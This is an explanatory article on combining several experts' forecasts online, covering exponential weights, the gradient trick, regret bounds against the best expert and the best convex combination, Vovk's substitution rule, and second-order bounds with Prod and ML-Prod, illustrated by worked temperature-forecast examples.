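# Combining several experts' forecasts online: second-order regret bounds and Kalman filtering

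## What does it mean to combine experts' forecasts online, and how is success measured?

Forecasters usually have several predictions of the same quantity. A weather service, for example, runs a handful of numerical models, and an electricity company may keep one model for winter and another for public holidays. Combining forecasts means turning these predictions into one, most often by a weighted average. Combining them *online* means that after every outcome, the forecaster checks how each source did and adjusts the weights before making the next prediction.

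Rules for choosing the weights come from two traditions. The first, called "prediction with expert advice", developed in machine learning and game theory and assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. The second comes from statistics and engineering and starts from a probability model. Both share a basic set-up.

Any source of one forecast per round counts as an *expert*, whether it is a person, a physical model or a formula. There are K experts and T rounds, and the *learner* is whoever does the combining. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, combine temperature forecasts at 33 French weather stations, and their protocol is the usual one. In round t:

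1. Each expert k announces a forecast x(k,t).
2. The learner chooses weights p(1,t), …, p(K,t), none of them negative and all summing to one, and announces the combined forecast ŷ(t) = Σₖ p(k,t) x(k,t).
3. The outcome y(t) appears.
4. The learner and every expert incur a loss that depends on how far off they were.
5. The learner computes the weights for round t + 1.

The weights in step 2 may depend on anything the learner has seen so far, but not on y(t). Such an average is called a *convex combination*. It always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast, so if every expert's forecast is too warm on a given day, the combination is too warm as well.

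Real applications sometimes change the protocol slightly. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, forecast US economic growth and point out that a forecaster predicting several quarters ahead must set new weights before the latest outcomes are known. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, allow experts to sit out some rounds, since a winter model is of little use in July. Regret against an expert then counts only the rounds in which that expert took part.

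### Two comparators

Most of what follows uses the *square loss*, (forecast − outcome)². A miss of 3 degrees adds nine times as much loss as a miss of 1 degree.

Total loss alone is a poor measure of the learner's skill, because the experts may all be bad and the learner has only their forecasts to work with. So the theory measures *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of some comparator. Against expert k it is

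R(k,T) = Σₜ [ (ŷ(t) − y(t))² − (x(k,t) − y(t))² ].

The regret for a single round is called the *instantaneous regret*, r(k,t). The best expert is the one with the smallest total loss over all T rounds, so nobody knows which expert it is until the end. Negative regret means the learner beat the comparator. The usual aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero or below.

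A more demanding comparator is the best *fixed convex combination*, the single set of weights q = (q₁, …, q_K) that would have given the smallest total loss if the learner had used it in every round. This comparator is never worse than the best expert, because putting all the weight on one expert is also a convex combination, and it can be much better. Suppose expert A is always 2 degrees too high and expert B always 3 degrees too low. Under squared loss, A loses 400 over 100 rounds and B loses 900. But weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B give an error of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 in every round, so the total loss is zero. A learner who copied A would have zero regret against the best expert but a regret of 400 against the best combination.

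An identity that Pfitzner and colleagues use shows where the gain comes from. For any weights,

(ŷ − y)² = Σₖ pₖ (xₖ − y)² − Σₖ pₖ (xₖ − ŷ)².

The first sum is the average of the experts' losses, and the second is the spread of their forecasts around the combined one. For a given average loss, the combined forecast has a lower loss when the experts disagree more. In the example, the average loss is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, and the spread is also 6.

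The identity also clarifies how two definitions of the learner's loss are related. Like some other papers, *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) uses the weighted average of the experts' losses, not the loss of the averaged forecast. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped in the forecast, as the square loss is), the loss of the averaged forecast is never larger than the weighted average of the losses. A regret bound proved for the weighted average therefore also holds for the averaged forecast.

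The gap between the two comparators also appears in data, although real experts are rarely as neatly opposed as A and B. In the French temperature records, which run from March 2020 to September 2023, the best expert for each station and forecast horizon had a root mean squared error of 1.37 °C. The best fixed convex combination had an error of 1.23 °C, which is about a fifth lower in terms of square loss.

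Both comparators are the same in every round, so low regret doesn't guarantee that an algorithm adapts when different experts become the best. During ten days of one December in Chamonix, only two of the experts in the French study stayed close to the observed temperatures, but those two were poor on average and their learned weights stayed near zero. Pfitzner and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the algorithms compete with the best single expert or the best single combination, rather than with the best *sequence* of experts.

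### Exponential weights by hand

The standard rule for updating the weights is *exponential weights*. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, credit it to Littlestone and Warmuth and to Vovk. The learner starts with equal weights, and after each round multiplies every expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), then rescales so that the weights again sum to one:

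p(k,t+1) = p(k,t) exp(−η ℓ(k,t)) / Σⱼ p(j,t) exp(−η ℓ(j,t)),

where ℓ(k,t) is expert k's loss in round t. The number η, the *learning rate*, sets how strongly one round's losses move the weights. Applied round after round, the rule makes each weight proportional to exp(−η × the expert's total loss so far). Only differences between experts matter: adding the same amount to everyone's loss changes nothing.

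This example uses three forecasters, A, B and C, over three days, with η = 0.1. Temperatures are in degrees, and each triple gives the figures for A, B and C in that order.

| Round | Forecasts | Weights | Combined forecast | Outcome | Experts' losses | Learner's loss | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 23, 18 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 20.33 | 21 | 1, 4, 9 | 0.44 | −0.56, −3.56, −8.56 |
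| 2 | 19, 21, 16 | 0.457, 0.338, 0.205 | 19.06 | 18 | 1, 9, 4 | 1.13 | −0.43, −11.43, −11.43 |
| 3 | 22, 24, 20 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 22.00 | 23 | 1, 1, 9 | 1.00 | −0.43, −11.43, −19.43 |

The second row of weights is calculated from the first day's losses. The three factors are exp(−0.1) = 0.905, exp(−0.4) = 0.670 and exp(−0.9) = 0.407. Dividing each by their sum, 1.982, gives 0.457, 0.338 and 0.205. By the end of round 2, B and C have the same total loss, 13, so they get the same weight in round 3 even though they went wrong on different days.

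The weights would have shifted faster with a larger η. With η = 1, A's weight would already be 0.95 after the first day. As η grows without limit, the learner copies whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far, and as η shrinks to zero, the weights stay equal.

After three rounds the learner has lost 2.57 in total and A, the best expert, has lost 3, so the learner's regret against the best expert is −0.43. The best fixed convex combination for these three days puts weight 0.56 on B, 0.44 on C and none on A, for a total loss of about 1.26. It does better than A alone because B is always too high and C always too low, so their errors offset each other. The learner's regret against this combination is +1.31, and it is set to grow because exponential weights keep moving towards A.

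### The gradient trick

The rule scores each expert alone, but an expert's value depends on how much it would improve the mixture. The *gradient trick* fixes this by changing the losses that go into the rule, without changing the rule itself.

Write ℓₜ(p) for the loss of the combined forecast in round t, seen as a function of the weights p. Its slope with respect to expert k's weight, taken at the weights pₜ that the learner actually used, is g(k,t) = 2(ŷ(t) − y(t)) x(k,t) for the square loss. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, which gives the first line below. The second line only rearranges it, using the fact that the qₖ sum to one:

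ℓₜ(pₜ) − ℓₜ(q) ≤ Σₖ (p(k,t) − qₖ) g(k,t)

= Σₖ qₖ [ Σⱼ p(j,t) g(j,t) − g(k,t) ].

The square bracket is an instantaneous regret against expert k, in a game where expert k's loss is g(k,t) and the learner's loss is the weighted average of these losses. Summing over the rounds shows that the regret against q is at most a weighted average of the regrets against single experts in this substitute game, which can't exceed the largest of them. So any algorithm that keeps its regret against the best expert small will also keep its regret small against every fixed convex combination, if the learner feeds it g(k,t) in place of the real losses. Devaine and colleagues give the argument in this form, which needs only a convex loss with a slope (or, at a kink, a subgradient).

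On the first of the three days the combined forecast was 0.67 too low, so the substitute loss is lowest for the expert who forecast highest. With η = 0.1, the new weights are 0.307 for A, 0.458 for B and 0.235 for C. B gains the most weight, although A had the smallest error. The next day the combined forecast is 1.21 too high, and weight shifts to C. Over the three days the gradient version does worse than the plain rule, with a total loss of 3.81 against 2.57, because its weights are still changing sharply. If the same three days repeated for years, the plain rule would settle on A and lose 3 per cycle. The gradient version, with a learning rate small enough for the number of rounds, would approach the best combination's loss of 1.26 per cycle.

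Exponential weights with this substitution go back at least to *Exponentiated Gradient Versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (1994), which used the components of the squared error's gradient in the exponents of a multiplicative update. *CRPS Learning* (2021), on combining probability forecasts, notes that this method is commonly called "exponentiated gradient aggregation". It adds that for bounded outcomes and an exp-concave loss, the method competes with both the best expert and the best convex combination. A loss ℓ is exp-concave if exp(−ηℓ) is concave in the forecast for some η above zero, as the square loss is on a bounded range.

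The bound that comes with the trick is somewhat looser than the one against single experts, so a gain in practice isn't guaranteed. On the French data, the trick helped slightly. Exponential weights with a learning rate that adapted to the losses had a root mean squared error of 1.27 °C on the plain losses and 1.25 °C with the trick. Both errors were lower than the best expert's but higher than the best combination's, which was 1.23 °C.

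### A guarantee for every sequence, or the best estimate under a model

The derivation above assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. From this *individual-sequence* standpoint, the outcomes are an arbitrary list of numbers, and the guarantee has to hold for every list, including one that an opponent chose to make the learner perform badly. Devaine and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold for all sequences of electricity consumption and do not rely on a stochastic model.

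Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, explain why such a guarantee has to be relative. Every sequence has some predictor that gets it exactly right, so the learner can't compete with all possible predictors, and the comparator must come from a limited class. For any deterministic predictor, there is also a sequence on which it does as badly as possible in every round. No learner can guarantee a low loss on every sequence, but it can guarantee a loss not much above the comparator's. If the experts are poor and their errors don't cancel, the combined forecast will be poor too.

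In the *probabilistic* approach, we model how outcomes and forecasts arise, then choose the prediction with the smallest expected loss given everything observed so far. Ballarin and colleagues recall that, for the square loss, this prediction is the conditional expectation of the outcome. When the model is linear with Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter computes this expectation exactly by recursively updating the mean and variance of a hidden quantity that changes over time.

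With a statistical model of the experts' errors, the learner can compute the best weights and the expected loss before seeing any outcomes, which a regret bound doesn't allow. Suppose the learner knows that two experts have independent errors with mean zero and variances 1 and 4. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected square loss is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. With exponential weights, the learner would start at one half each and have to learn from the outcomes which expert is better.

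That promise holds only if the model is correct, though. If the two experts' errors actually have a correlation of 0.9, the same weights give an expected loss of 1.38, which is worse than using the first expert alone. More rounds don't help a learner who never revisits the assumed correlation. Over enough rounds, a learner with a regret guarantee would do at most slightly worse per round than the first expert, whatever the correlation.

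In practice the true model is rarely known, and the two standpoints are closer than they look. Merhav and Feder describe a setting between them, in which the data come from an unknown random source and the predictor must work almost as well as if it knew the source. Ballarin and colleagues run regret algorithms but treat the experts' losses as random with stable averages. This assumption may suit many applications better than the worst case does. When one expert is clearly best on average, it gives bounds on expected regret that stop growing with the number of rounds. Pfitzner and colleagues call the adversarial picture too pessimistic for temperature, since forecasts don't affect the weather.

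## How small can the regret be made?

The smallest regret a learner can guarantee depends on the loss function and on the comparator. Against the best of K experts over T rounds, exponential weights guarantee a regret of order √(T ln K) for any convex loss with values between 0 and 1, and for some of these losses no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order. For the square loss, the same rule with a larger learning rate has a regret bound that does not grow with T. The smallest guaranteed regret is larger against the best convex combination of the experts, even under the square loss.

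### The bound for any bounded convex loss

The standard proof is in the textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. It is easiest to follow with the help of a quantity called the *mix loss*:

m(t) = −(1/η) ln Σₖ p(k,t) exp(−η ℓ(k,t)).

The mix loss is a soft minimum of the experts' losses in round t. It never exceeds the weighted average of those losses, and it approaches the smallest loss as η grows.

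Write L(k,t) for expert k's total loss after t rounds, and W(t) for the sum of exp(−η L(k,t)) over all experts, so that W(0) = K. Exponential weights set p(k,t) = exp(−η L(k,t−1)) / W(t−1), which makes the sum inside the logarithm equal to W(t)/W(t−1). When we add up the rounds, everything cancels except the first and last W:

Σₜ m(t) = −(1/η) ln (W(T)/K) ≤ L(k,T) + (ln K)/η.

The inequality holds for every expert k because W(T) is at least as large as each of its terms. So the total mix loss is at most the best expert's total loss plus (ln K)/η.

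What remains is the gap between the learner's loss and the mix loss. Hoeffding's lemma states that if a random variable X lies between a and b, then for any number s,

ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b − a)²/8.

Let X be the loss of an expert drawn at random with probabilities p(k,t), and let s = −η. With losses between 0 and 1, the lemma gives Σₖ p(k,t) ℓ(k,t) ≤ m(t) + η/8. The learner's own loss is no larger than this weighted average, because the loss is convex. Summing over T rounds gives

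regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to shift weight away from bad experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln K / T), where it equals **√(T ln K / 2)**.

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136 and the regret is at most 33.9, or 0.034 per round. Doubling the number of experts raises the bound only to 38.7, but quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the original bound. For losses between 0 and M, the bound is M times as large.

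This choice of η requires the learner to know T in advance. The learner can avoid this by restarting the algorithm on periods of growing length, each with its own η, but this multiplies the bound by about 3.41. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that letting the learning rate fall over time, as η(t) = √(8 ln K / t), gives a smaller bound of 2√(T ln K / 2) + √(ln K / 8), or 68.4 in the example.

### Why coin flips rule out anything better

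Suppose each outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every expert forecasts 0 or 1 by flipping their own coin, and the loss is the absolute error, |forecast − outcome|. If the learner forecasts z, the expected loss is z/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1/2, whatever z is. So every learner's expected total loss over T rounds is T/2.

Each expert expects to lose T/2 as well, but the comparator is the luckiest of the K experts. An expert's total loss has a standard deviation of √T/2, and when K is large, the best of K independent normal variables lies about √(2 ln K) standard deviations from the mean. The luckiest expert therefore beats T/2 by about

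(√T/2) × √(2 ln K) = √(T ln K / 2),

which is the upper bound again. If the regret averages this much over all possible flips, at least one particular sequence must produce that much or more. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that it is extremely rare for upper and lower bounds to agree so closely.

The agreement is exact only in the limit of many rounds and many experts. The best of ten normal variables lies on average 1.54 standard deviations from the mean, so with K = 10 and T = 1,000 the coin flips give a regret of at least about 24.3, compared with the guarantee of 33.9. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, prove a lower bound for finite K and T that has the right constant in the limit. Their explicit formula is loose for small pools, and with 1,000 rounds it rises above zero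 only when there are tens of thousands of experts.

Under the square loss, the same coin flips don't hurt the learner. A learner who forecasts 1/2 every time loses 1/4 per round, or 250 over 1,000 rounds, while the luckiest of the ten experts loses about 476. Hedging between experts who disagree lowers the learner's expected loss under the square loss, but not under the absolute loss in this game.

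### A constant bound for the square loss

Exp-concavity makes this reward precise. For a fixed outcome y, let f(z) = exp(−η(z − y)²). Its second derivative is

f″(z) = −2η f(z) [1 − 2η(z − y)²],

which is zero or negative as long as (z − y)² ≤ 1/(2η). Now suppose that every expert's forecast lies within D of the outcome in every round. Any weighted mean of the forecasts then also lies within D of the outcome, so f is concave over the whole relevant range if η = 1/(2D²). Adjakossa, Goude and Wintenberger (2020), in *Kalman Recursions Aggregated Online*, use the same calculation for the predictive risk.

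Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values. Applied to the combined forecast ŷ(t), it gives

exp(−η(ŷ(t) − y(t))²) ≥ Σₖ p(k,t) exp(−η(x(k,t) − y(t))²).

The right-hand side is exp(−η m(t)), so the learner's loss is at most the mix loss. The extra η/8 per round has disappeared, and only the starting cost remains:

regret ≤ (ln K)/η = **2D² ln K**.

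For K = 10, T = 1,000 and D = 1, this bound is 4.6. The square losses then lie between 0 and 1, so the general bound of 33.9 also applies. After 100,000 rounds, the general bound has grown to 339, while this one is still 4.6. The general bound is smaller only when T is below 8 ln K, about 18 rounds here. The learning rate also no longer depends on T, so it can be set without knowing the number of rounds in advance.

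*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) attributes the difference between the two rates to the gap between average loss and mix loss. Without exp-concavity, this gap is of order η times the spread of the experts' losses in that round. To limit the sum of the gaps over T rounds, the learner has to reduce η, which increases the (ln K)/η term in the regret bound. Data-dependent bounds use the observed spread, whereas Hoeffding's lemma assumes the worst case. The pinball loss, which scores quantile forecasts, is piecewise linear and not exp-concave, so it gets the slower rate.

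The averaging is essential. Audibert notes in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* that an algorithm that only picks one of the available predictors is in general not optimal, even when its target is the best single predictor. The guarantee covers the losses the learner incurs, but a high-probability bound on the predictive risk requires a different algorithm.

The weakness of this bound is its dependence on D. The learner must know D beforehand, and one bad miss by one expert is enough to make it large. In the three-day temperature example, the largest miss was 3 degrees, so η = 1/18 and the bound is 18 ln 3 = 19.8. This bound is useless after three days, but it would be the same after three thousand. If the largest possible miss is 10 degrees, the bound for ten experts is 460. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) warns that a bound proportional to the largest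 squared error can be excessively large, even though it appears not to depend on T.

The learner can also start with unequal weights. If expert k starts with weight q(k), the same proof bounds the regret against that expert by 2D² ln(1/q(k)). Suppose D = 1 and one trusted expert out of ten starts with half the weight, while the other nine split the rest equally. The bound is then 1.4 for the trusted expert and 5.8 for each of the others.

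The dependence on K cannot be removed either, for essentially any loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an argument for this due to Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth. The rounds are divided into log₂ K stages, and the experts are numbered in binary, with one digit for each stage. In each stage, experts whose digit is 0 give one forecast and those whose digit is 1 give another. An opponent can make the learner suffer the worst two-expert regret in every stage. Since every string of digits belongs to some expert, one expert was on the better side every time, and the learner's regret against that expert is at least log₂ K times the two-expert regret.

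### Vovk's substitution rule

The proof for the square loss only needs a forecast whose loss is at most the mix loss for every possible outcome. The weighted mean is one such forecast when η is small enough, but other choices allow a larger η. A loss is *η-mixable* if a forecast with this property exists for any weights and expert forecasts. A *substitution function* maps the weights and expert forecasts to such a forecast for the learner, and the resulting algorithm is Vovk's *aggregating algorithm*.

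For forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, let m₀ be the mix loss if the outcome turns out to be 0, and m₁ the mix loss if it turns out to be 1. The learner can compute both before forecasting. Vovk's rule is

ŷ = 1/2 + (m₀ − m₁)/2.

This choice makes ŷ² − m₀ equal to (1 − ŷ)² − m₁, so the learner is equally safe against either outcome. With η = 2, neither difference is ever positive, and the same holds for outcomes between 0 and 1. *Integral Mixability* (Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev, 2019) gives the corresponding formula for any interval of width D and reports that the square loss is mixable with η = 2/D² but exp-concave only up to η = 1/(2D²). The larger value reduces the regret bound by a factor of four, to **(D²/2) ln K**. With ten experts and D = 1, the bound is 1.15, against 4.6 for the weighted mean.

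All forecasts and outcomes must lie in a known interval of width D, which is slightly stricter than the earlier condition that each forecast be within D of the outcome.

Suppose one expert forecasts 0 with weight 0.9 and another forecasts 1 with weight 0.1. The weighted mean is 0.1. If the outcome is 1, its loss is 0.81, which exceeds the mix loss of 0.753 at η = 2, so the proof fails. Vovk's rule forecasts 0.146 instead. Its loss is 0.729 if the outcome is 1 and 0.021 if the outcome is 0, both below the corresponding mix losses of 0.753 and 0.045. The rule moves the forecast slightly towards the unlikely outcome, which reduces the learner's loss if that outcome occurs.

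For binary outcomes, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) reaches the same bound of (ln K)/2 by applying Hoeffding's lemma to the two outcomes instead of to the experts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report a lower bound that matches the constant for any mixable loss as K and T grow, so no algorithm can improve the constant in the worst case.

For the absolute loss, no substitution rule can guarantee a loss as low as the mix loss. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves this with two equally weighted experts who forecast −1 and +1, and an outcome that can be either value. In both cases, one expert loses 0 and the other loses 2, so the mix loss is below their average loss of 1. But any forecast is at least 1 away from one of the outcomes.

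### Competing with the best convex combination

There are K experts but infinitely many convex combinations, so the ln K term in the regret bound for the best expert does not carry over to the best combination. One solution is to treat every set of weights q as an expert and run exponential weights over all of them. The proof then uses a small region around the best q in place of the single best expert. If this region is a copy of the whole set shrunk by a factor λ, it holds at least λᴷ of the starting weight, and its members lose at most λT more than the best q when losses lie between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi choose λ to balance the region's small starting weight against this extra loss, and obtain a regret of at most (K/η) ln(eηT/K) for an exp-concave loss. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, but almost in proportion to K.

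The gradient trick replaces the square loss with a linear one, which isn't exp-concave, so the constant bound no longer applies. If all forecasts and outcomes lie in an interval of width D, the substitute losses of any two experts differ by at most 2D², and the general bound becomes D²√(2T ln K). With K = 10, T = 1,000 and D = 1, this bound is 67.9, compared with 98 for the mixture over all weights. After 100,000 rounds the mixture has the smaller bound, 190 compared with 679 for the gradient trick.

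With many experts, regret of order √T is unavoidable, as coin flips again show. Let the outcomes and the forecasts of 1,000 experts all be independent flips between −1 and +1, for 1,000 rounds. A learner who forecasts z has an expected square loss of 1 + z² per round, so the best policy is to forecast 0 and lose 1,000 in total. Any single expert loses close to 2,000, but the comparator may now be an average of the luckiest 100 experts, chosen after the outcomes are known. Each of them agrees with the outcome in about 528 rounds, and averaging removes most of the noise in their forecasts, so the combination loses only about 900, which is about 100 less than the learner. Averaging the noise down far enough takes roughly √T lucky experts, so the effect appears once the number of experts K exceeds √T.

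Gerchinovitz and Yu (2011), in *Adaptive and optimal online linear regression on ℓ1-balls*, prove that the change of regime occurs when K is of order √T, for arbitrary sequences. Their comparators are all weights whose absolute values sum to at most a fixed limit. With a limit of one, these give the convex combinations of the experts' forecasts and their negatives. If forecasts and outcomes also have the same maximum size, the change occurs at K = √T/2. The regret is at most of order K ln(1 + √T/K) below this threshold and at most of order √(T ln(1 + 2K/√T)) above it. No algorithm can improve on these bounds by more than logarithmic factors.

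The upper bound for large K relies on a sampling argument. We draw m experts at random with probabilities q, allowing repeats, and average their forecasts equally. If the forecasts lie in an interval of width D, this average has a variance of at most D²/(4m) around q's forecast, so some choice of m experts has a total loss at most TD²/(4m) above q's. There are at most Kᵐ such choices, and competing with all of them adds at most 2D²m ln K to the regret. In the example with ten experts, m = 7 gives a total bound of about 68, nearly the same as the gradient trick. But this method needs weights for up to ten million averages, while the gradient trick needs only ten weights. Gerchinovitz and Yu likewise describe their optimal algorithm as computationally inefficient and show that a gradient version of exponential weights comes close to it when K is large.

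The threshold is the same when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, gives the optimal excess risk per prediction as K/T when K is at most √T, and √(ln(eK/√T)/T) when K is larger. Multiplying by T gives the order of the total regret, which grows from √T at K = √T to √(T ln K) when K is well above √T, for example K = T.

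In the table, the losses are bounded, and the convex losses also have bounded slopes.

| Comparator | Loss | Optimal order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | Convex in general, such as absolute loss | √(T ln K) |
| Best expert | Square | ln K |
| Best convex combination | Convex in general, such as absolute loss | √(T ln K) |
| Best convex combination, K up to √T | Square | K, up to logarithmic factors |
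| Best convex combination, K well above √T | Square | √(T ln K) |

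## What is a second-order bound, and how can one algorithm achieve it for every expert?

The general bound of √(T ln K / 2) grows with every round, even when all the experts have the same loss and the weights make no difference. A *second-order bound* replaces T with a sum of squares, such as the sum of an expert's squared losses, or of the squared differences between the learner's loss and the expert's. On easy data this sum can be much smaller than T. To benefit from it, the learner needs a learning rate that suits the sum, but the sum differs from expert to expert and the learner doesn't know it until the last round.

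From here on, the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, ℓ̂(t) = Σₖ p(k,t) ℓ(k,t), so the instantaneous regret is r(k,t) = ℓ̂(t) − ℓ(k,t). Losses lie between 0 and 1 unless another range is given.

### Prod

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues classify regret bounds by their main term. A *zero-order* bound depends only on the number of rounds and the range of the losses. A *first-order* bound depends on a sum of losses, usually the best expert's total loss L, and a *second-order* bound depends on a sum of squares. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, suppose the best expert loses 0.1 in 990 rounds and 1 in the other ten. Its total loss is 109 and its sum of squared losses is 19.9. Leaving out constants, the zero-order term √(T ln K) is 48.0, the first-order term √(L ln K) is 15.8, and the second-order term is 6.8. Second-order bounds are also less sensitive to outliers. If losses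 can be as large as M, the first-order term becomes √(M L ln K), so one extreme loss increases the weight of every other loss, whereas it adds only its own square to a sum of squares.

To prove a bound of this kind, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced an algorithm called *Prod*. It starts with weights w(k,0) = 1/K and, after every round, multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × that expert's loss, whereas exponential weights would multiply it by exp(−η × loss). In round t, the learner uses the weights w(k,t−1), rescaled to sum to one.

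The proof uses one inequality:

ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for all x ≥ −1/2.

To check it, let f(x) = ln(1 + x) − x + x². The derivative is x(1 + 2x)/(1 + x), which is negative between −1/2 and 0 and positive above 0. So for x ≥ −1/2, f is smallest at x = 0, where it equals zero.

Now let W(t) be the sum of all the weights after round t, so W(0) = 1. Because W(T) is at least as large as expert k's own weight, the inequality with x = −ηℓ(k,t) gives

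ln W(T) ≥ −ln K − η Σₜ ℓ(k,t) − η² Σₜ ℓ(k,t)².

On the other side, each round multiplies the total weight by exactly 1 − ηℓ̂(t). Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, ln W(T) is at most −η Σₜ ℓ̂(t). Putting the two together and dividing by η, we get

R(k,T) ≤ (ln K)/η + η Q(k), where Q(k) = Σₜ ℓ(k,t)².

This holds for every expert k and every η up to 1/2. If Q(k) were known in advance, the best η would be √(ln K / Q(k)), and the regret would be at most 2√(Q(k) ln K), provided that η is at most 1/2.

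### The variance bound

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved a second-order bound for ordinary exponential weights. Its sum of squares is built from the variance of the experts' losses within each round:

v(t) = Σₖ p(k,t) (ℓ(k,t) − ℓ̂(t))².

The general proof bounds the gap between the learner's average loss and the mix loss by η/8 in each round, but this can be replaced by a bound that depends on the variance v(t). When η is at most 1, the inequality eᵃ ≤ 1 + a + (e − 2)a², which holds for a between −1 and 1, limits the gap to (e − 2)η v(t). If all the experts with substantial weight do about equally well in a round, v(t) is close to zero, and so is the gap.

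Write V for the sum of v(t) over all rounds. The learner can compute the running total, and it never falls, so the learning rate can follow it: η is the smaller of 1 and 1.07√(ln K / V so far). With this rate, the regret against every expert is at most

4√(V ln K) + 2 ln K + 1/2.

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the constant 4 makes this bound larger than the general bound of 33.9 unless V is below about 22.5, and V can be as large as 250.

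One advantage over Prod is that the bound doesn't depend on the zero point of the losses. Adding 0.5 to everyone's loss increases Q(k) but leaves v(t) and the regret unchanged. A change of units rescales the regret and the bound by the same factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider both properties natural, since a guarantee for temperature forecasts shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster uses Celsius, Fahrenheit or Kelvin.

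The drawback, as Gaillard and colleagues point out, is that the bound is the same for every expert, although some experts are harder to compete with than others. Suppose expert A has weight 0.9 and expert B has weight 0.1, and their losses differ by 1. The learner's loss is 0.1 away from A's and 0.9 away from B's, so the squared instantaneous regret is 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, while the variance is 0.09. If A is the best expert, a bound that used A's squared regrets instead of the variance would have a main term a third as large, ignoring constants.

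Newer work still uses both types of sum. In *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) use a single sum for all experts, but weight the squared regrets by the curvature of the function that turns regrets into weights. They acknowledge that a separate sum for one expert can be much smaller than theirs.

### Impossible tuning

Prod's bound has a separate sum for each expert but only one learning rate, η. The rate that suits an expert with Q(k) = 25 is four times the rate that suits one with Q(k) = 400. An obvious approach is to tune η for whichever expert is leading.

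The *doubling trick* restarts the algorithm with a new rate whenever an unknown quantity outgrows the last guess. It works only if that quantity never falls. The number of rounds never falls, but the leader's sum of squares can. Suppose that in the first 100 rounds, expert A has 40 rounds with a loss of 1 and 60 with no loss, while expert B loses 0.5 every round. A leads with a total loss of 40 to B's 50, although A's sum of squares is 40 and B's is only 25. Then A loses 1 in each of the next 20 rounds and B loses nothing. When B takes the lead, the leader's sum of squares drops from about 50 to 25. By then the learner has spent more than 100 rounds with a rate chosen for A.

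Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the largest sum of squares that any leader had so far. That quantity never falls, but it can be much larger than the final leader's sum. A bound of order √(Q(k) ln K) for every expert at once seemed unachievable, and Gaillard and colleagues call this obstacle the problem of "impossible tunings".

### One learning rate per expert

Gaillard and colleagues avoided the problem by changing what goes into the squares. They replaced the expert's loss with the instantaneous regret r(k,t), and gave each expert its own learning rate ηₖ. Their algorithm is *ML-Prod*, short for "Prod with multiple learning rates". In each round:

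1. The learner sets p(k,t) proportional to ηₖ w(k,t−1).
2. The losses appear, and the learner computes r(k,t) for every expert.
3. Each weight becomes w(k,t) = w(k,t−1) (1 + ηₖ r(k,t)).

An expert who did better than the learner gains weight, and one who did worse loses weight.

The extra factor ηₖ in step 1 makes different rates possible. In round t, the total weight changes by Σₖ ηₖ w(k,t−1) r(k,t), which is proportional to Σₖ p(k,t) r(k,t). This weighted average of the instantaneous regrets is always zero, because the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. So the total weight stays at 1, whatever the rates.

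For example, suppose A and B both start with w = 0.5 and have rates of 0.5 and 0.1. The learner gives A a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.833 and B the remaining 0.167. If A's loss is then 0.6 and B's is 0, the learner's loss is 0.5, and the instantaneous regrets are −0.1 for A and +0.5 for B. A's w falls to 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and B's rises to 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.525, which still add up to 1.

The rest of the proof follows Prod. Since the total weight is 1, expert k's weight is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. With rates of at most 1/2, the inequality ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² gives

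0 ≥ ln w(k,T) ≥ −ln K + ηₖ R(k,T) − ηₖ² S(k), where S(k) = Σₜ r(k,t)².

Dividing by ηₖ, we get

R(k,T) ≤ (ln K)/ηₖ + ηₖ S(k).

Each expert's bound now contains only that expert's own rate. If the learner knew every S(k) in advance, it could set ηₖ = √(ln K / S(k)) for each expert k, and its regret would be at most **2√(S(k) ln K)** against all experts simultaneously.

If there are ten experts and 1,000 rounds, and the learner's loss differs from the best expert's in only 20 rounds, then S(k) is at most 20, because each difference is at most 1. The best rate is √(2.303/20) = 0.34, and the bound is 2√(20 ln 10) = 13.6, compared with 33.9 for the general bound. The losses in the other 980 rounds can be any size, as long as the learner and the expert have the same loss in each round. If the expert loses 0.5 in every round, Q(k) is 250, and Prod's bound with hindsight tuning is 48.0.

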